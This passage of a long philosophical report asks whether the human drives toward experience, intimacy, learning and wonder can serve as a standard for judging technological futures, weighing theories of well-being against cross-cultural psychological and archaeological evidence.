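# Human drives toward experience, intimacy, learning and wonder as a standard for judging technological futures

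## The claim and its five premises

People seem always to have sought new experiences, closeness to others, knowledge and wonder. Some writers on technology use these four pursuits to judge possible futures. In their view, a technology is worth having if it lets people experience more of the world, grow closer to one another, learn more and feel wonder more often. A technology that leaves people with less of these makes things worse, even if they become richer or more comfortable. The subject lies between futures studies and the philosophy of well-being, the branch of ethics concerned with what makes a life go well for the person living it.

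In this report, a drive is a lasting human disposition to seek something, such as company or knowledge. The object of a drive is the thing sought, such as a friend or a true answer, rather than the feeling of having got it. A technological future is a way the world could go because of one or more technologies, judged as a whole.

The claim appears mostly in essays, which state it loosely. In a Long Now Foundation essay, a former leader of IBM's Watson Education project calls humanity, meaning the capacities to feel, intuit, yearn, imagine and love, "the compass" for the age of artificial intelligence, and asks for surroundings in which wonder serves as a guide. Schneider, in *We need raw awe*, criticises life on screens for keeping people from the mystery and wonder of the world. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Contrasting Human Futures* (2017), by the futures researcher Jennifer Gidley, compares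 "human-centred" futures with "technotopian" ones. Her human-centred futures rest on a picture of people as kind, fair and consciously evolving, while her technotopian futures rest on a mechanistic picture and lead to technological and genetic enhancement. Gidley oversimplifies on purpose, as she admits, and this weakens the comparison. She judges the technotopian future before comparing it with the alternative, calling it "dehumanising" in the sentence that introduces it.

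Comparing two invented futures is a fairer test. In the comfortable future, machines grow the food, heat the houses and cure most illnesses within a day. Everyone has a screen that plays whatever suits their mood. Nobody feels lonely, because the household programs make agreeable conversation, but few people could name a friend who would notice if they moved away. The schools have closed because they had no pupils, and nobody objected.

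In the harder future, medicine has not improved for decades, the houses are draughty, and most adults work long, tiring weeks. Money and ingenuity went instead into telescopes that anyone can book, cheap trains, and translation good enough to convey jokes. A fifty-year-old bus mechanic is halfway through a geology course. Neighbours eat together most evenings, and many people have a close friend with whom they share no language.

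The comfortable future ranks higher if futures are judged by comfort or health, but the harder one ranks higher if they are judged by the four drives. Many readers will side with the drives here, though perhaps with some unease. People want comfort too, so its absence from the list needs an explanation. The people in the comfortable future also do not want more learning than they have. And if enough children in the harder future died of curable diseases, the ranking would surely reverse, but nothing said so far specifies how many deaths that would take.

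### What the four drives cover

The drive toward experience is the disposition to undergo things first-hand, such as tasting food or climbing a hill. "Experience" is more useful here in the narrow sense of meeting a world through a body. If it covered every conscious state, any future with a conscious person in it would satisfy the drive. *All Aboard for Virtual Utopia?* (Hasselberger, 2024), an essay on virtual travel, starts from the idea that humans are embodied animals, nearly always in motion. In this narrow sense, the comfortable future offers less experience than its hours of entertainment would suggest.

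Intimacy means being close to particular people and being known by them, as friends, lovers, siblings, or parents and children.

Learning means finding out how things are, and people do it for more than one reason. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the delight humans take in discovery from what it calls the value of information, an estimate of how useful new information would be in a given situation. A mining company drills test holes for the value of information, while a child turns over stones on a beach out of delight in discovery. The drive toward learning is the child's disposition, so a future could gather information on a huge scale without anybody in it having that drive.

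Wonder is the response to what is vast, strange or beyond understanding. It overlaps with learning, but people can feel wonder at an eclipse they already know how to explain, and they can learn a list of irregular verbs without feeling any.

A related list names care, reasoning, beauty and awareness. These correspond roughly to intimacy, learning, wonder and experience, but none of the pairs matches exactly. Care fits worst because it is much wider than intimacy. A night nurse, for example, cares for strangers. Care is also work that a machine can take over. Christian (2025), discussing Ray Bradbury's story of an automated house, observes that the house has replaced human labour in the senses that economic statistics leave out, above all care. But a machine that does the chores of care does not become intimate with anyone by doing them. Reasoning is an ability as well as a drive, so a person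 can be good at it and dislike it, and people also learn a great deal by looking or being told. Beauty is a quality of things and wonder is a response to them, so a familiar tune can stay beautiful after it stops astonishing anyone, and a flood can astonish without being beautiful. Awareness is only the condition for having experiences at all, and even a prisoner in a blank cell has it.

### Desire, value and well-being

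A drive is a lasting disposition, such as one toward company, and it differs from a desire. A woman with that drive may want to see her brother on Sunday. This desire ends after the visit, but the drive continues. Value differs from both, because to call her brother's company valuable is to judge that it is worth having, and people often want things that are not worth having.

Instrumental goods are worth having only for what they bring. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as its example, and reserves the word "wellbeing" for what ultimately makes a life go well. The distinction matters in the comfortable future, where machines supply everything useful that learning used to provide, including crops and cures. Anyone who still regrets that the schools have closed must think learning is good in itself.

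Well-being also concerns what is good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting. The painting's serenity is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. The four drives mainly concern what is good for the people who live in a future. How fairly those people treat one another seems to be a separate matter, except to a welfarist, who holds that well-being is the only value.

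Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three families, a scheme that goes back to Derek Parfit in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, which criticises the scheme, quotes his wording. Hedonist theories hold that the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. Desire-based theories hold that it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout life. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they fulfil.

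A hedonist can say little against the comfortable future. A simple desire theorist can say little more, because hardly anyone there wants what they lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood can either stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside, though he might have been better off leaving. For such reasons, some desire theorists count only what a person would want if fully informed. This helps the case for the harder future but doesn't settle it, since a fully informed person can still want something odd. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass, and some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Only a list theorist whose list includes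 knowledge and friendship can prefer the harder future without further argument.

None of these theories follows from a description of what people seek. The fact that people seek company does not establish the judgement that company is good, since people also seek cigarettes. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case do not imply a statement about what ought to be the case unless a further claim connects them. G. E. Moore added in 1903 that whatever natural property someone equates with goodness, one can still sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. William Frankena replied in 1939 that a question can be sensible even if the answer is yes.

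Because of the gap between "is" and "ought", anyone who makes the claim about the four drives must add a premise about value and defend it. The gap does not refute the claim. Some older arguments from human nature include such a premise. *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (Grisez, 1965) describes the common reading of Thomas Aquinas, in which a person first finds in conscience the command to do good and avoid evil, and only then consults human nature.

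### The argument set out

No single writer gives the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers, including the essayists above, and some of them would probably reject parts of it.

1. Universality premise: people everywhere and throughout history are moved by the four drives.
2. Selection premise: there is a principled reason to be guided by these drives and not by others such as domination or status.
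3. Value premise: that people are so moved makes the objects of the drives good, or is evidence that they are.
4. Transfer premise: the standard stays correct for altered humans and for minds that are not human.
5. Ranking premise: futures can be compared by how far they fulfil the drives.

Conclusion: the four drives are a reliable basis for judging technological futures.

Whether the four drives are universal is a question for historians and psychologists. If this premise is false, the drives may only reflect the tastes of one class or period. The premise is worth checking because people who write essays about the future are presumably more curious than most, and may overestimate how widely others share these drives.

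The argument needs the selection premise because people also seek to outrank and dominate others, and these drives may be just as common. Excluding them requires a better reason than disliking them. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes one possible reason, which is that curiosity, fairness and cooperation accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often do not.

The claim needs the transfer premise only because technology could change people themselves as well as their surroundings. Gidley cites Nick Bostrom's account of transhumanism, in which medicine and technology would be applied directly to human biological limits, and people changed that much might not have the same drives. Philosophers of well-being already disagree about a similar question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most think a single account is right for every individual whose life can go well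 or badly, while others want one theory for humans and another for non-humans, or one for adults and another for children. Someone who wants different theories for different beings will find the transfer premise hard to accept.

The ranking premise requires a way to compare two futures when one has more friendship and the other has more learning, and it assumes that the four drives cover most of what matters. Aristotle held that an account of the best life must leave nothing out. By that test, critics need only show that one more thing, such as freedom from pain, makes people better off to prove the list too short. A defender could reply that an incomplete standard may still rank most futures correctly if the missing goods tend to rise and fall with the listed ones, but they do not in the two invented futures.

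### Three roles for the drives

Under the value premise, the drives are either the source of value or evidence of it, which are two different claims. Some people would be content with a weaker third claim, that the drives are merely a shared starting point for people who disagree about value.

If the drives are the source of value, the premise has to be that the objects of the four drives are good because people are moved toward them. A desire theorist can hold this, and so, in another form, can a perfectionist, who thinks that a good life develops what is central to human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the desire theorist's form and sides with Aristotle, who thought that desire follows opinion. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, rather than the reverse. Parfit's example of an addictive drug illustrates the problem. The drug is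 free and always available, gives no pleasure, and leaves anyone who takes it with a fierce desire for more every morning and severe suffering if they go without. Taking it would secure a lifetime of fulfilled desires, but nobody has any reason to start. Also, if learning is good because people want it, then people who have stopped wanting to learn lose nothing when schools close. The perfectionist can avoid both results by denying that cravings or a lack of curiosity express human nature, but must then explain what does.

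If the drives are evidence, the premise becomes that people's attraction to these things is a sign that the things are good, whatever makes them good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a view of this sort when it describes a list theory with a "desire-based epistemology", in which people discover which things are good through what they would want. On this version, the loss of curiosity in the comfortable future does not make learning worthless, just as a broken thermometer does not cool the room. The premise would fail if people would have had the same drives whether or not the objects were good. The drives would then indicate nothing, even if the objects happened to be good. An argument that the drives arose this way would be what philosophers call a debunking argument, which attacks a belief by tracing it to a cause that has nothing to do with whether it is true.

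A shared starting point requires neither claim. People who disagree about value only need to accept the objects of the four drives as good enough to begin from. A hedonist and a Catholic can both regret a future without friends, the hedonist for the lost pleasure and the Catholic for other reasons. Arguments about where the drives came from don't affect this version, because it doesn't claim that the agreed goods are really good. It fails when the agreement is shallow, for instance when everyone praises learning but half of them rank it below obedience. Everyone who agrees can also be wrong. And the parties have no argument to offer someone outside the agreement, such as a contented resident of the comfortable future.

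How strong the universality premise needs to be depends on which role the drives play. If a desire theorist treats them as the source of what is good for people, only the people whose good is at stake need to have them, and it doesn't matter what the ancient Egyptians wanted. If the drives are evidence of what is good, the Egyptians matter a good deal, because peoples who sought the same things without contact with one another provide stronger evidence than a single people does. If the drives serve as a shared starting point, it is enough that the people now arguing have them in common.

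### What "reliable" means

A basis for judging futures is reliable if it seldom passes bad futures or fails good ones, across the futures people use it on. Both kinds of error are easy to produce in hypothetical cases. Imagine a version of the harder future in which nine tenths of the people have even better telescopes and more time with their friends, while the remaining tenth do the heavy work under guard. The total of fulfilled drives may exceed that of any society so far, so a standard that only adds them up would pass this bad future.

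People might try travel, universities and large cities, then choose to settle in quiet communities where good medicine keeps them well and very little happens. They would live at peace, somewhat apart from one another, and learn almost nothing new. This future would score low on experience, intimacy and learning. Many would still call it good, and if they are right, the standard gives the wrong result here.

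Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A critic who demands high scores on all four drives will approve fewer bad futures but also reject more good ones. One error may also do more harm than the other. A society that wrongly rejects a good technology can sometimes adopt it later, while one that wrongly adopts a bad technology may be unable to reverse the decision, so a cautious person might accept several wrongful rejections to avoid one wrongful adoption. The same four drives might also work well as a standard for decisions about telephones in schools but badly for judging a world whose inhabitants are no longer human.

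Counting the errors requires an independent idea of which futures are bad, and there is no definitive list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all theories of well-being, including hedonism, ultimately rest on reflective judgement, which argument can improve but which can still be wrong. The most anyone can do is test the four drives on cases where judgement is firm, such as the tenth who work under guard, and then apply them with less confidence where it is not.

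## Whether people everywhere are moved toward these things

The universality premise is that the four drives move people everywhere and have done so throughout history. One hermit doesn't refute it, just as one man who has lost a leg doesn't refute the claim that humans walk on two legs. But it isn't obvious how many exceptions would refute it. That depends on what kind of claim about human beings the premise is, and philosophers of biology have argued for decades about the possible kinds.

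### What "human nature" has to mean here

One candidate is an essence, a set of properties that all humans and only humans have, and that makes them human. Reason and language are the traditional examples. In 1986 the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that evolution leaves no room for such an essence. *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery 2008) sets out his reasoning. Members of a species vary, partly because they develop in different conditions, so a trait that all of them have and no other species has would be a rare and temporary accident. Even if such a trait existed, membership in the species would depend on descent rather than on the trait, so a newborn who will never speak is still human because her parents are.

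Hull also argued against the fallback view that an animal counts as human if it has enough traits from a long list. Biologists who tried to sort organisms by clusters of traits found that they could draw the boundaries in indefinitely many ways. Most people in the later debate grant Hull's point against essences, according to a review of Maria Kronfeldner's *What's Left of Human Nature?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If the universality premise needed an essence, it would fail, and it would also imply that an incurious person is less than fully human. Kronfeldner (2018) treats this implication as a real danger, because people have long used talk of human nature to rank women and other races as less human.

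Machery defends a more modest idea, that human nature consists of the traits humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. He compares it to a field guide's description of a bird. Walking on two legs counts, and so does fear at a sudden noise, even though some people with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain, don't feel that fear and many other animals do. The traits can change over time, and nothing is wrong with a person who lacks one. Machery excludes the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds, because people learn it by touching water. He includes shame, which is probably a modified form of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes.

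Kronfeldner thinks the phrase "human nature" combines several ideas, and that no fact about the world makes one of them the real one. *Being Human is a Kaleidoscopic Affair* (2024) separates them. A descriptive nature is the typical human way of life. An explanatory nature consists of the biologically inherited resources that help produce that way of life. A classificatory nature is whatever determines who counts as human, which may be nothing more than descent from other humans. A practice can belong to our descriptive nature without belonging to our explanatory nature. Burying the dead, for example, has long been typical of people, but they need not inherit it biologically. Kronfeldner objects that Machery's test lets in too much, because cultures also evolve. She would rather people stopped using the term "human nature".

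The premise that people everywhere have these drives describes what people seek, and it can be true whether the drives are inherited or learned. People everywhere could seek company, for example, even if each generation had to teach the next to do so. Where the drives come from does matter to other parts of the argument. A learned drive could disappear within a few generations if a society stopped teaching it. An inherited drive would probably last longer, but it would also have the same cause in every people, so agreement among peoples who never met would be weaker evidence that its object is good.

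Kronfeldner points out that a purely descriptive claim can make almost any trait typical by describing it abstractly enough. Few people enjoy fermented shark, more enjoy fish, and practically everyone enjoys some food. Similarly, "everyone seeks knowledge" may be true only because "knowledge" covers particle physics, village gossip and livestock prices. A finding that people share a drive is therefore more useful when it describes specifically what they seek.

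"People throughout history" could also refer to different groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* distinguishes *Homo sapiens*, which split from its relatives an estimated 150,000 years ago, from behaviourally modern humans, who had symbols and complex tools and whom many date to 50,000 years ago. A still narrower group is people since farming began about 12,000 years ago, who evolved the skills for living in large, impersonal societies. Written records cover less than half of that last period, and the evidence for earlier times is bones, stones and pigment.

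### Intimacy

Psychologists usually study the drive toward intimacy as part of a wider need for belonging. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) proposed that humans have a pervasive drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships. Satisfying this drive takes frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few people and a stable bond in which they care about one's welfare. Freud, Maslow and others had made similar suggestions, mostly without testing them systematically. Baumeister and Leary ran no new experiment, but they searched existing research for evidence for and against the idea. Leary and Gabriel (2022) recall in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* that wider interest in the subject followed.

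Baumeister and Leary first listed criteria for a fundamental motivation. It should operate in nearly all circumstances, influence both thought and feeling, apply to everybody, and not derive from another motive. People who can't satisfy it should suffer in their health or adjustment. They said their hypothesis would be false if many people lived happy, healthy lives in isolation.

Much of the evidence concerns how readily people bond. In the Robbers Cave study, researchers divided boys who had never met into two groups, and strong loyalties appeared quickly. When the researchers later gave the two hostile groups common goals, the boys largely adjusted to being one group. Henri Tajfel and colleagues sorted people into categories they thought too trivial to produce favouritism, intending to add other factors until it appeared, but it appeared immediately. People favoured their own group even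 when experimenters had assigned them to it by lottery, which complicates any attempt to build a standard on human sociability.

People also resist ending bonds that are no longer useful. Members of temporary training groups promise to hold reunions, but few happen. Most people who receive a Christmas card from a stranger send one back. Women in prison commonly form substitute families, in which they act as one another's parents, children and grandparents. Four decades after the Second World War, the veterans with the strongest ties were those who had been through heavy combat together and lost friends in it.

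Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. In one experiment, people who received electric shocks together liked each other more than people who didn't, but the effect was significant only among firstborns. Baumeister and Leary acknowledge that experiments on ending serious relationships would be unethical, so that part of their case rests on observation. They call it "plausible (but unproven)" that the need to belong is part of humanity's biological inheritance. Their claim that people in every society belong to small face-to-face groups rests on brief statements by other scholars, one from 1946. Most of the detailed findings come from the West.

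The need to belong that Baumeister and Leary describe also differs from intimacy, which includes being known. They think a young man with no family or close friends might satisfy this need through a radical political movement. They expect that a new partner can eventually replace an old one, and suggest that believing that someone cares may be enough, whether or not the feeling is mutual. Their review therefore gives good evidence for a drive toward lasting company but weaker evidence for a drive toward being known. The evidence for the latter includes the findings that children focus on one particular person although they could attach themselves to anyone available, and that good friendships do not make up for a bad marriage.

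Louis Tay and Ed Diener's *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011) used a much wider sample, drawn from the Gallup World Poll, of 60,865 people in 123 countries surveyed between 2005 and 2010. The poll covered food and shelter, safety, social support and love, respect, mastery, and freedom to choose how to spend one's time. In every region, people who had more of these also reported greater well-being. Food and shelter were most closely linked to how people rated their lives overall, while social ties and respect were most closely linked to positive feelings. These links mostly held whether or not people's other needs were met, so even among people who were short of food, those with someone to count on tended to feel better.

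These are correlations, and cheerful people may find it easier to make friends. Tay and Diener's survey also shows what goes with well-being rather than what people seek, and people can benefit from things they would never look for, such as vaccines. But Baumeister and Leary provide evidence about what people seek, and together with the survey it makes intimacy, or at least company, the best supported of the four drives.

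### Learning and wonder

Studies of infants can look for curiosity in children too young to have been taught it. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of events on a screen and recorded when they looked away. The infants tended to lose interest when the next event was very predictable or very surprising, and watched longest in between. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, showed eleven-month-olds a ball that seemed to pass through a solid wall. Afterwards the infants preferred that ball to a new toy, and they banged it on the table. Infants who had seen an object seem to float tended to drop it instead, so both groups were apparently testing what had surprised them.

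All these infants lived in the United States. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013), in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, studied records of young children's everyday talk made in the late 1970s in communities in Belize, Kenya, Nepal and American Samoa. The children often asked for information, but they asked "why" questions, which seek explanations, much less than American children do. In many places it is rude for a child to ask an elder "why", so the difference may reflect manners more than curiosity. Still, children who seldom ask for explanations will hear few of them, and may grow up expecting fewer.

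Curiosity is harder to establish in adults. Tay and Diener's measure of mastery, which included whether people had recently learned something, was associated with well-being, but mastery was not the need most closely linked to any of their three measures of well-being. Adults everywhere want to know some things for practical reasons, such as where to find water for a herd or whether the rent is going up, but this doesn't show the delight in discovery that the drive toward learning consists of. Surveys rarely separate practical interest from that delight, so the universality of adult curiosity is less well established than most people who write about it assume.

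Psychologists mostly study wonder under the name of awe. In *Awe* (2023), the psychologist Dacher Keltner describes 2,600 accounts of awe that he and his colleagues collected from people in 26 countries. The most common cause was other people's courage, kindness or strength, ahead of nature, music or religion. Nearly everybody will give a story of awe when asked for one, so the study can show what awe is about in different places but not whether some people hardly ever feel it.

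Razavi and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Experience of Awe*, gave a questionnaire about feeling awe to people in the United States, Iran, Malaysia and Poland, and average scores differed between the countries. In part of *Awe, the Diminished Self, and Collective Engagement*, Bai and colleagues (2017) asked travellers from 42 countries to draw themselves, some at a viewpoint in Yosemite National Park and others at a busy tourist quarter in San Francisco. The travellers at Yosemite drew themselves smaller. They had gone to some trouble to see the valley, so this is one of the few studies in which people had plainly sought the thing that awed them. But people who travel to California to see Yosemite aren't typical of their countries.

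The capacity for wonder is probably very widespread, and its causes overlap a good deal across cultures. In most awe research, however, people report what they have felt, not what they seek, and someone can feel awe at an eclipse without ever having wanted to see one.

### Experience

The closest thing to a direct test of the drive toward experience comes from Shigehiro Oishi of the University of Chicago and his colleagues, who study the psychologically rich life. *A psychologically rich life* (Oishi and Westgate, 2022) describes this as a life full of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. In 2020, Oishi and colleagues published a survey that asked people from nine countries how much they valued a psychologically rich life, a happy life and a meaningful life, and then had them choose one.

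Many people included psychological richness in their description of an ideal life. When they had to choose only one kind of life, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent picked the happy life, depending on the country, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent picked the meaningful one, Scientific American reported. Between 6.7 and 16.8 per cent picked the rich life, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life*, which lists the countries as the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Angola. Guideposts' *What Is Happiness to You?* gives the total sample as 3,728, which is a little over 400 people per country on average, so 6.7 per cent of a typical national sample would be fewer than thirty people.

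Oishi and his colleagues rightly stress that the minority is too large to ignore, but the majority matters more for the universality premise. Guideposts describes happiness, as psychologists usually understand it, in terms of comfort, safety, stability and contentment. The comfortable future, with its screens and closed schools, offers roughly that. Half to two thirds of the people in these countries might well prefer that future for themselves, though the question they answered didn't involve giving up friends to get it.

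A forced choice measures priority, so someone who picks a happy life over a psychologically rich one may still want a good deal of experience. In a second study, more than a quarter of the American participants thought that undoing their biggest regret would have made their lives psychologically richer, which suggests that people miss variety more than they plan for it. Psychological richness is also an imperfect measure of the drive toward experience, because that drive is for meeting the world through a body, and a person can lead a psychologically rich life largely through novels.

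*Differing worldviews*, a paper on how people's outlooks relate to these three kinds of life, reports that the best predictor of a psychologically rich life is openness to experience, one of the five broad personality traits psychologists commonly measure. Happiness is more closely associated with extraversion and emotional stability. Everyone has some openness, but in different degrees. This variation doesn't contradict the claim that the drive is universal, but it means a future full of novelty would suit some people far better than others.

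### Before writing

Surveys don't cover most of human history, so people usually rely on old images, which they take as signs of wonder or imagination, and on the skeletons of people who seem to have needed help to survive.

The age of the oldest known images has risen quickly. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (Oktaviana and colleagues, 2024) reports a painting on Sulawesi that shows a pig with three human-like figures. *Rock art from at least 67,800 years ago in Sulawesi* (Oktaviana and colleagues, 2026) reports a hand stencil from a small island nearby. Both ages are minimums because the researchers can't date the pigment itself. Instead, they measure the decay of uranium to date the thin mineral crust that formed over the pigment.

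Critics of the method point out that water can wash uranium out of a crust and make it look older than it is. The fiercest argument has been over Spain. *U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neandertal origin of Iberian cave art* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2018) reported ages of more than 64,000 years for markings in three caves there. As far as anyone knows, modern humans had not yet reached Spain, so the makers would have been Neanderthals. *Still no archaeological evidence that Neanderthals created Iberian cave art* (White and colleagues, 2020) disputed both the dates and the conclusion.

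Even with exact dates, we would not know why people made these images. Wonder is one good explanation, but people might also have painted the pig to teach children about hunting, mark a clan's territory or pass the time. A hand stencil shows only that somebody wanted a mark of their hand on a wall. People in Indonesia made images with no known practical use at least 67,800 years ago, and people in Europe, Africa, Australia and the Americas later did so too.

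Ancient skeletons also suggest that people cared for one another. *Survival against the odds* (Tilley and Oxenham, 2011) describes a young man who lived in northern Vietnam roughly 4,000 years ago. He was paralysed from childhood or adolescence and survived for about another ten years, which he could hardly have done unless others fed, washed and moved him. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde and colleagues, 2024) describes part of the skull of a Neanderthal child from Spain, more than 140,000 years old. Abnormalities in the inner ear point to Down syndrome, along with deafness and severe dizziness, and the child lived to at least six.

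In *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?* (1991), Katherine Dettwyler argued that archaeologists underestimate what disabled people can do for themselves and for others, and that a disabled person's survival is weak evidence of how the group treated them. Monkeys with badly deformed limbs sometimes live to adulthood without much help. Her objection is much stronger for milder disabilities than for the paralysed man in Vietnam. Even his bones are evidence of care but not necessarily of intimacy, because his group may have looked after him out of love, duty or fear of his ancestors. If the Neanderthal case holds up, though, the disposition to care for dependants beyond infancy may be older than *Homo sapiens*, in which case no human society would have had to invent it.

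### What people say they value

The survey evidence so far concerns one drive at a time. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), by Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi, compared many values at once, and its results fit poorly with the list of four drives. People rated how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz and Bardi used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries and checked the results against samples of schoolteachers in 56 countries and students in 54.

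People's rankings of values agreed across countries more than most people expected. Benevolence, meaning concern for the people one has regular contact with, ranked at or near the top almost everywhere, along with self-direction and universalism, a concern for all people and for nature. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked at the bottom. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the worldwide average, where 1 means perfect agreement.

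Benevolence is close to care and fairly close to intimacy. Self-direction includes curiosity but also independence and freedom, so its high rank is only partial evidence of a drive to learn. No separate value covers wonder, and the nearest items, such as a world of beauty, fall under universalism. Stimulation, which means excitement, variety and daring, is the closest match for the drive toward experience. Most cultures rank it near the bottom, which fits what Oishi's team found with a different method nearly twenty years later.

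Schwartz and Bardi think the ranking is so similar everywhere because societies need cooperation and so teach people to prize the values that support it. If so, the survey may partly record what people have learned to praise. The low rank of power supports this, since many people who rate power as unimportant go to great lengths to get it. People may also have a stronger drive toward experience than their ranking of stimulation suggests, because a community gains little by praising restlessness. But anyone who discounts that ranking for this reason would also have to doubt the high score for benevolence.

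Agreement on broad values can also hide growing disagreement over narrower ones. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. The divergence was greatest between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries grew more alike. Many social scientists had expected values to converge as countries grew richer and more connected. These findings don't show that people differ in wanting friends, but one of the survey's standard questions is whether children should learn obedience at home, and a society's answer affects how much a curious child gets to find out.

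All the experimental work also has a sampling problem. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, pointed out that about 96 per cent of the participants in a sample of leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12 per cent of the world's population. When researchers did test other peoples, even on seemingly basic matters such as how long a line looks, Westerners were often unusual. Many of the participants were also undergraduates, who have chosen to spend years learning and so are a particularly bad sample for estimating how curious human beings are. Infants are a better sample, provided that studies also recruit them outside university towns.

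The broadest current data come from the Global Flourishing Study, which follows the same people over several years. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) published its first results, covering more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, in *The Global Flourishing Study*. Participants rated their happiness, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and financial security from 0 to 10. Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest, though part of the gap may reflect how people use rating scales, since Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends. Several middle-income countries scored higher than richer countries on relationships and purpose but lower on financial security. These results are evidence against the idea that people turn to close relationships only once they are rich. They provide little evidence about the other three drives, because the main index doesn't measure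 learning, wonder or new experience.

### What people have in common

The case is strongest for intimacy. Across very different societies, people want a few others whom they see often and who care what happens to them. This desire is fairly specific, so people share more than the word "intimacy", though Baumeister and Leary's version of it doesn't include being known by those others. Societies differ over whether these should be, for example, cousins, a husband or the members of a monastery.

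People very likely share a drive to learn, at least as infants, but what they want to learn about diverges early, because adults differ over which questions a child may ask and which answers are worth having. A Talmudic scholar and a tracker in the Kalahari may be equally curious and have no interest in each other's subject. This is compatible with the premise, which is only that people have a drive to find things out. But two societies that both praise "learning" may agree less than they appear to, because one may mean free inquiry and the other faithful memorisation.

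The evidence that people everywhere feel wonder is stronger than the evidence that they seek it. Of the four drives, the desire for experience has the weakest evidence of being universal. Most people seem to want some variety, but they differ widely in how much, and most choose comfort and the people they love over variety when they can't have both.

Most people in nearly every society therefore probably have all four drives to some degree, but the universality premise would be false if it meant that people everywhere rank these drives highest. The essayists often seem to need that stronger claim because they want the drives to outweigh comfort, yet survey respondents mostly favour comfort. A defender could reply that people rank badly, and that someone who has never had a psychologically rich life lacks the experience to reject one. That may be right, but the argument would then rest on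 a judgement about what people ought to want instead of what people everywhere do want.

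## Why these drives and not domination, status or cruelty

People who seek company and knowledge also seek to outrank one another, and some enjoy hurting others. The selection premise is that there is a principled reason to judge futures by the four drives and leave these others out. The evidence suggests that the drives toward domination and cruelty are old and widespread. They should be recent or local if bad societies produced them, so this evidence counts against excluding them on the grounds that only the four drives belong to human nature.

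### The age of the hostile drives

*The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) compiles causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. It counts every killing by a member of the same species, which for humans includes war, murder, infanticide and execution. Such killings cause about 0.3 per cent of deaths across mammals. Closely related species tend to kill at similar rates, so the researchers could estimate a human rate from the rates of our relatives. The estimate was 2 per cent, because humans descend from primates that already killed one another fairly often. The rate in prehistoric bands and tribes was roughly the same, but it was higher in many later periods and is lower in modern states. Species that live in groups, which are the most capable of friendship, also kill their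 own kind more often than solitary species do.

Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) object in *Origins of violence* that a total of this kind combines acts with different functions, such as infanticide, cannibalism and the killing of adults. They recorded each form of aggression separately in 100 kinds of primate. Infanticide occurred in 65 per cent, and the killing of adults from another group in 22 per cent. Primates that squabbled often were no more likely to kill. "Aggression" is therefore probably several dispositions, and a reason to exclude one may not apply to the rest.

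Death rates also don't measure motive. A male monkey that kills an infant may gain a mate by it without any appetite for killing. The figures therefore show that violence is old, but we can learn little from them about cruelty, the desire for someone's suffering for its own sake.

The evidence that people seek status is more direct. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews research on people's desire for respect and voluntary deference from others, using criteria much like those Baumeister and Leary used for belonging. It concludes that status is a fundamental motive too. People nevertheless rank power low in surveys of values like Schwartz and Bardi's. Anyone who includes intimacy in the standard because it meets those criteria needs a further reason to exclude status.

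Kindness and hostility may even have evolved together. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated groups of early foragers. Each person was either altruistic or selfish toward their own group, and either tolerant or hostile toward outsiders. An altruist gave up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 units, which the group's 26 members shared equally. The altruist got back less than 0.001 units and would have done better to contribute nothing. Hostile people also lost out, because they missed the gains from dealing with tolerant outsiders. Without war, selection within groups would tend to eliminate both traits.

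In the simulation, the probability that two groups met peacefully was the tolerant share of one multiplied by the tolerant share of the other. Even if nine tenths of each group were tolerant, about one meeting in five would be hostile (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). A hostile meeting was more likely to become a war if one side had many more fighters. Only people who were both altruistic and hostile fought, because selfish people would not risk death for the group. After a war, the winners' children resettled the losers' land. Groups with many hostile altruists therefore spread, even though each fighter would have left more descendants by not fighting.

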